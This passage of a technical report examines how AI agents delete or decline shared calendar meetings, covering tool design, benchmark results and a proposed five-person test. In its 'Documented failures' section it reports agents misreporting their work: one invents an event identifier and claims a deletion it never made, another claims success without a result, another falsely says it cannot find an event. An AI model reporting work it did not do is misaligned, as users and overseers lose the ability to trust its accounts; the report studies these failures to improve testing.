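A preview, or dry run, shows what a call would do without doing it. Little Bear Apps' preview of an update shows how many people would get an email and any refusal the real call would produce.

In Skeptomenos's google-workspace-mcp-advanced, the deletion tool runs as a preview unless the model sets `dry_run` to false, so a model that calls it carelessly deletes nothing. But the tool's description gives its return value as a message confirming the deletion and doesn't include a different result for a preview. A model could take the preview's response as proof that the event is gone and tell Ana so, and the meeting would go ahead. A preview should begin with a clear statement such as "Nothing deleted yet".

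A preview also doesn't guarantee that a person sees it, because the model can run the preview and then immediately make the real call. If the developer wants Ana's approval, the assistant's software has to stop and wait for it, as with the confirmation forms that Google's servers return. Waiting takes time, and it doesn't work for an assistant that tidies calendars overnight, when nobody is there to approve changes. Such an assistant should leave shared meetings unchanged and list them for a person to review in the morning.

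### Choices for a developer

#### Separate tools for separate effects

The comparison favours different tools for cancelling and declining, with descriptions that refer to each other. A developer could write the first one like this:

```
cancel_meeting
Cancels a meeting for every attendee and emails them.
Works only if the calendar's owner is the organizer.
To leave somebody else's meeting, use decline_meeting.
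To let the others meet without the organizer, do not use this tool.
  calendar_id   required
  event_id      required
  scope         required: one_date, this_and_following or whole_series
  message       optional; all attendees can read it
```

Good names aren't enough if a general `delete_event` is still available alongside them, as Microsoft's server shows. A third tool, perhaps called `remove_entry`, should work only when removing the entry affects no one else, as with Ana's preparation hour or a meeting that its organizer has already cancelled.

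The drawback is a longer list of tools. Google points out that an agent can perform better with fewer tools to choose from, and longer descriptions take up part of the text a model can handle at once, even when the user is asking about something else. An assistant that mostly reads calendars may do better to load the removal tools only when somebody wants to remove something.

#### A required scope

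Making `scope` a required parameter prevents the assistant from cancelling nine reviews just because it had the identifier of the series. But a model has to fill in a required value even if the user never gave one, and agents tend to make up missing details. The server should therefore reject any call that combines `one_date` with the identifier of a series. The parameter has no use for a single meeting, but the model still has to fill it in.

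#### Role checks in code

A description can only influence a model, whereas a check in the server's code applies whatever the model has understood. ZatesloFL's Google Workspace MCP Server already confirms that an event exists before deleting it. At that point, the server could read the organizer too, at little or no extra cost:

```
event = read(calendar_id, event_id)
if organizer.self is not true:
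    return "Not cancelled. Ana organizes this meeting.
            Use decline_meeting to decline for Ben."
```

This gives Google Calendar the protection that Graph's `cancel` has, and the error includes the next step. Like Graph's check, it doesn't help when a delegate's assistant picks the wrong calendar. Strict checks will also block some legitimate requests, such as those for events missing role information, and the user will have to handle those manually.

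#### Leaving deletion out

Glama's *Google Calendar* describes a server whose developer chose the strictest solution and removed the tools for updating and deleting events. The developer's stated reason is that Google has no permission that lets a program create events but not change or delete them. Without these tools, the model can't cancel or move meetings, so the user has to do both. The server still has permission to delete events, so the protection fails if someone restores the tools or obtains the server's login.

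#### Results that report the effect

Finally, a tool should return enough for the assistant to tell the user what happened. After cancelling one review for Ana, the result could be:

```
"operation": "cancelled",
"calendar_owner": "ana@example.com",
"dates": ["2026-10-13"],
"dates_still_on": 8,
"emails_requested_for": ["ben@...", "chloe@...", "dev@...", "eva@..."]
```

With this, a model doesn't have to guess whether the other reviews are still on. The developer has to do more work, because the calendar returns an empty response to a deletion, so the server must collect these facts before it deletes anything. The last field needs a careful name because the server knows only which emails it asked the calendar to send. Chloe has turned off her calendar emails, so a field called `notified` would lead the assistant to tell Ana that Chloe knows.

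## How AI agents perform on calendar removals

Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated calendars since at least 2024, and the best agents now complete almost every task in one of the earliest tests. But none of the tests reviewed here measures whether an agent can choose correctly between declining and cancelling a meeting.

### A calendar without organizers

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with a calendar, an inbox and three other databases. The agent can search, read, create, update and delete calendar events. Of the 690 tasks, 110 concern only the calendar. They include "Cancel my next meeting with yuki" and "Delete the next Annual Budget Planning Session meeting", and the agent carries out both with the same tool, `delete_event`.

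Each of the 300 events has only five fields:

```
event_id            00000013
event_name          sync up
participant_email   luis.ortiz@atlas.com    <- one other person
event_start         2023-08-01 09:00:00
duration            90                      <- minutes
```

The events have no organizer, response or recurrence rule, and the deletion tool has no notification setting. Ana's and Ben's copies of a meeting would look the same, so an agent couldn't take their roles into account. In one group of tasks, a colleague is leaving the company and the user wants to cancel all future meetings with them. That makes sense when each meeting has one other participant. But if Dev left Ana's company, she would probably want to remove him from the weekly review and keep meeting the others.

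WorkBench scores a task by comparing all five databases with the correct final state. An agent that deletes the wrong meeting fails, and the test records the unwanted change as a side effect. But an agent can't fail for cancelling a meeting it should have declined, because the calendar can't represent a decline.

In 2024, GPT-4 completed 65% of the calendar tasks and caused side effects in 22% of them. It completed 43% of all 690 tasks in the benchmark. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of all tasks and caused side effects in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks. Less capable models still cause side effects much more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74.8% of tasks and caused side effects in 16.7%.

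Part of the improvement comes from changes to the test. Styles and Miller found that their corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Real calendars contain years of events, which makes finding the right one harder than in the test.

### What newer tests add

#### A copy of Google's interface

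*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on working copies of four business services, including Google Calendar. The agents write code that calls the same kind of interface as the real service. Of the 224 tasks, 60 use the calendar, and 53% of those involve deleting something, though not necessarily a meeting.

The test compares the whole simulated service before and after the task, and the agent scores zero if it makes any change the task doesn't call for. Calendar scores ranged from 41.4 out of 100 for Llama 4 Scout to 87.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. The nine models didn't include the most capable ones in the later WorkBench study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

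This test could detect an unwanted change to another person's calendar if the copy of the service reproduced that change. But it would probably miss a silent cancellation, because Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to the evaluation. Ana's assistant could delete the budget meeting with `sendUpdates` set to `all` or `none` and presumably get the same score, although with `none` Dev and Eva might still turn up.

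One published task includes deleting an event called "Failed Rocket Launch Viewing (Cancelled)". On a real calendar, the title alone wouldn't prove that the event had been cancelled, so an agent would have to check before deleting it.

#### Successful calls and failed tasks

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks, 12 of them classified by the paper as calendar-write tasks. The score combines automatic checks with the judgement of another language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, passing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error.

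Sonnet 4.5 passed two of the 12 calendar-write tasks. This result is weak evidence of how often the model would remove a meeting correctly, because the category also includes other calendar changes and, with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 5% to 45%.

Four models appear under the same names in both this test and the 2026 WorkBench study, with very different results:

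| Model | WorkBench tasks completed | EmailBench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 77.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4% | 22.8% |

GPT-5 has the highest score of the four models on WorkBench and the lowest on EmailBench. The settings may differ between the two tests, and some EmailBench tasks required tools or data that the agents didn't have. But when Singh and colleagues excluded 54 tasks with possible access problems, the pass rates fell further. A high score on one office test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on another, and even weaker evidence of how it will handle a real calendar.

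EmailBench also uses data centred on one person. A test would have to include the calendars of Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva to show whether a deletion cancelled the review for them too.

#### Asking about an unclear request

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including a calendar. The test, which *ARE* (2025) also describes, compares every change an agent makes with a list of correct actions, so an agent fails if it deletes the right meeting but also deletes one it shouldn't.

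One group of scenarios tests whether agents ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 51.9% of these, compared with 69.2% of the scenarios that mainly required a long series of changes. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 24.2% and 57.9%. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. The difference matters for a request such as Ana's "remove the review", where the change is easy but the assistant needs to ask a question first.

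In Gaia2, other people can change things while the agent works. For example, an attendee can delete a calendar event, and the agent gets a notification. The published scores don't show whether agents perform better as organizers or as attendees.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), also called Toolathlon, tests agents on 108 tasks across 32 applications and scores the final state of those applications. Its overall score covers too many kinds of work to show how well an agent removes meetings.

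#### Tasks that avoid the choice

Some recent tests include calendar tasks that don't require an agent to choose between declining and cancelling. In a scheduling task from *AM-Bench* (2026), the agent lists possible times and drafts an invitation, but doesn't change a calendar. A task in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) asks the agent to delete obsolete bookings and leave the guest field empty, so it has nobody to notify. In a task from *AOHP* (2026), a test for phone agents, the agent texts a meeting's organizer to say that the user can't attend. The text doesn't record a response in the calendar.

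In a task from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), the user asks the agent to delete next month's wine tastings if any attendee is over 45, and replace them with new events that have no attendees. The agent looks up the attendees' ages, creates each replacement and deletes the original by its identifier. On a real calendar, the deletions could affect many people, and the agent would also need to check who organized each tasting.

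AuthorityLens comes closest to testing the scope of a cancellation, but it doesn't cover declining. The high scores on other tests therefore don't show whether an agent limits a removal to one person when it should, which is the question that matters most for Ana and Ben.

### Documented failures

#### Finding the wrong event

In one WorkBench task, a user asked GPT-4 to cancel the next meeting with Nadia, and it deleted a different meeting. In another, set on Monday 20 November, the user wanted to cancel all of Tuesday's meetings. The agent searched 28 November, a week too late, found nothing and left the meetings on the 21st in place. The agent in the ASPERA example acted a week too early.

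Styles and Miller report that the best models no longer update the wrong event. These models still sometimes miss events because the WorkBench calendar search returns at most five results, and an agent may treat those five as the complete list. If Ana asked it to cancel all future meetings with a client, it could cancel five, leave a sixth on both calendars and tell her it had finished.

#### Choosing the wrong operation

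The tests contain no clear case of an agent cancelling a meeting it should have declined. This isn't evidence that agents rarely make the mistake, because WorkBench offers only deletion and the other published results don't measure the choice between cancelling and declining.

A related mistake is to act when no action is needed. In one of the 2026 WorkBench failures, the user wanted a meeting with Dmitri only if he had overdue tasks. Two of his tasks were due that day but not overdue, and the model booked the meeting anyway. An agent could make the same mistake with "Cancel the review if nobody has finished the report", and that would affect everyone invited.

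#### Claiming success without making the change

*An Agentic Tale* (Lhotka, 2026), written in the voice of Lhotka's agent, RockBot, describes a calendar change that the agent reported but didn't make. A roundtable was on the user's calendar at the wrong time. RockBot said it had deleted the old event and created a new one, and it gave a 26-character event identifier. It had made up the identifier and hadn't called the calendar tool. The user found out by looking at the calendar.

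The agent then did call the tool, which reported success, but the new event appeared at 11:00 instead of 16:00 because the calendar server had ignored the time zone and treated 16:00 as UTC. Further attempts left four incorrect entries. A log of tool calls would have shown that the agent had invented the deletion, but finding the wrong time required reading the event back.

Pysklo and colleagues saw a similar false report in a controlled test with Box, a file-storage service. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an unsuitable part of the interface, got no useful result and still claimed to have finished.

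A false claim to have declined a meeting could be harder to notice than RockBot's false claim, because Google Calendar normally keeps declined meetings visible, so Ben would expect to still see the meeting.

#### Finding the event but not deleting it

The opposite problem appears in *AI Agent fails to delete Google Calendar event*, a forum post by szanyifbence that was online by April 2026. The post describes an agent for table reservations that could create a booking but couldn't later delete it. The agent's search returned the correct event identifier, but it never called the deletion tool. Instead, it told the user that it couldn't find the event.

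Nobody established the cause. Another forum member recommended a fixed sequence of steps, so that after finding the event, the agent wouldn't have to decide whether to delete it. This suits table reservations, where the request to cancel is clear. For a shared meeting, the sequence would also need to check the calendar owner's role, because otherwise the agent would cancel meetings wrongly more consistently.

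The reports from Lhotka and szanyifbence are anecdotes. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### A test for declining and cancelling

A small test could measure the missing skill by giving an agent almost the same request on Ana's calendar and on Ben's. The test would need simulated calendars and inboxes for all five people, with Dev and Eva relying on email for updates. The agent would need tools for declining and cancelling, and would have to find the calendar owner's role in the event data.

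| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | Organizer (Ana) or attendee (Ben) |
| Wording | "Remove", "Cancel" or "I can't make" |
| Scope | A single meeting, one date in a series, or the whole series |
| Added sentence | None, "The others should meet without me", or "Nobody should meet" |

These combinations give 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 cases. To keep past meetings from complicating the results, each series should start in the future. The correct response depends on the role and on what the user has said about the others:

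| Added sentence | On Ana's calendar | On Ben's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cancel if she said "cancel"; otherwise ask | Decline |
| "The others should meet without me" | Keep the meeting | Decline |
| "Nobody should meet" | Cancel for everyone | Change nothing and offer to write to Ana |

Sometimes the verb conflicts with the added sentence. If Ana says, "Cancel Tuesday's review. The others should meet without me," an agent that acts only on the first sentence will cancel a meeting she wants the others to hold.

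In six cases, the correct action in the answer key is to ask a question. Each of these should run twice, once with Ana saying the others should meet and once with her saying they shouldn't, which brings the total to 60 runs. When the agent offers to write to Ana for Ben, the simulated user accepts, so the test can check whether she gets the message.

#### Scoring all five people

A run passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

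```
calendars   all five show the right meetings, dates and responses
inboxes     everyone has the messages they need, and no false ones
timing      the agent changed nothing before getting a required answer
```

If Ana cancels, Dev and Eva must receive cancellation emails. If Ben declines, Ana's guest list must show his answer, and no cancellation emails may go out. Ben's calendar can show the meeting as declined or not show it at all, since both mean he isn't coming.

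Suppose Ana says, "Remove Tuesday's review. The others should meet without me." A test that checks only whether the entry disappeared from her calendar would give these results:

| What the agent does in Google Calendar | Effect on the other four | Entry-only test | Five-person test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes Ana's entry with `all` | All four get a false cancellation | Pass | Fail |
| Deletes Ana's entry with `none` | Ben and Chloe lose the review; Dev and Eva probably keep it | Pass | Fail |
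| Declines for Ana and keeps the meeting | The review goes ahead | Fail | Pass |

The entry-only test gets all three results wrong.

Researchers should report results separately for each type of correct response, because a single total could hide a serious weakness. An agent that always deleted the right entry and sent notifications would pass 30 of the 60 runs. It would get every decline and clear cancellation right, but fail whenever it had to keep a meeting, ask Ana a question or write to her for Ben.

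The results should also include the number of unnecessary questions. Otherwise an agent could score well by asking about everything, including the 39 cases that are already clear. Researchers could also count the people affected by each mistake, since one missing response from Ben does less damage than four false cancellations.

Sixty runs would be enough to reveal a large weakness but not to tell two good agents apart. If an agent passed 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, and larger for each type of response taken separately. Repeating every run three times would show whether the agent behaves consistently. Finding out whether the result applies more widely would require more wordings and meetings.

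The answer key also involves judgement. Some developers may think that when an organizer says "remove", the assistant should cancel the meeting without asking first. Publishing the final calendars and inboxes would let them score the same runs under their own rule.
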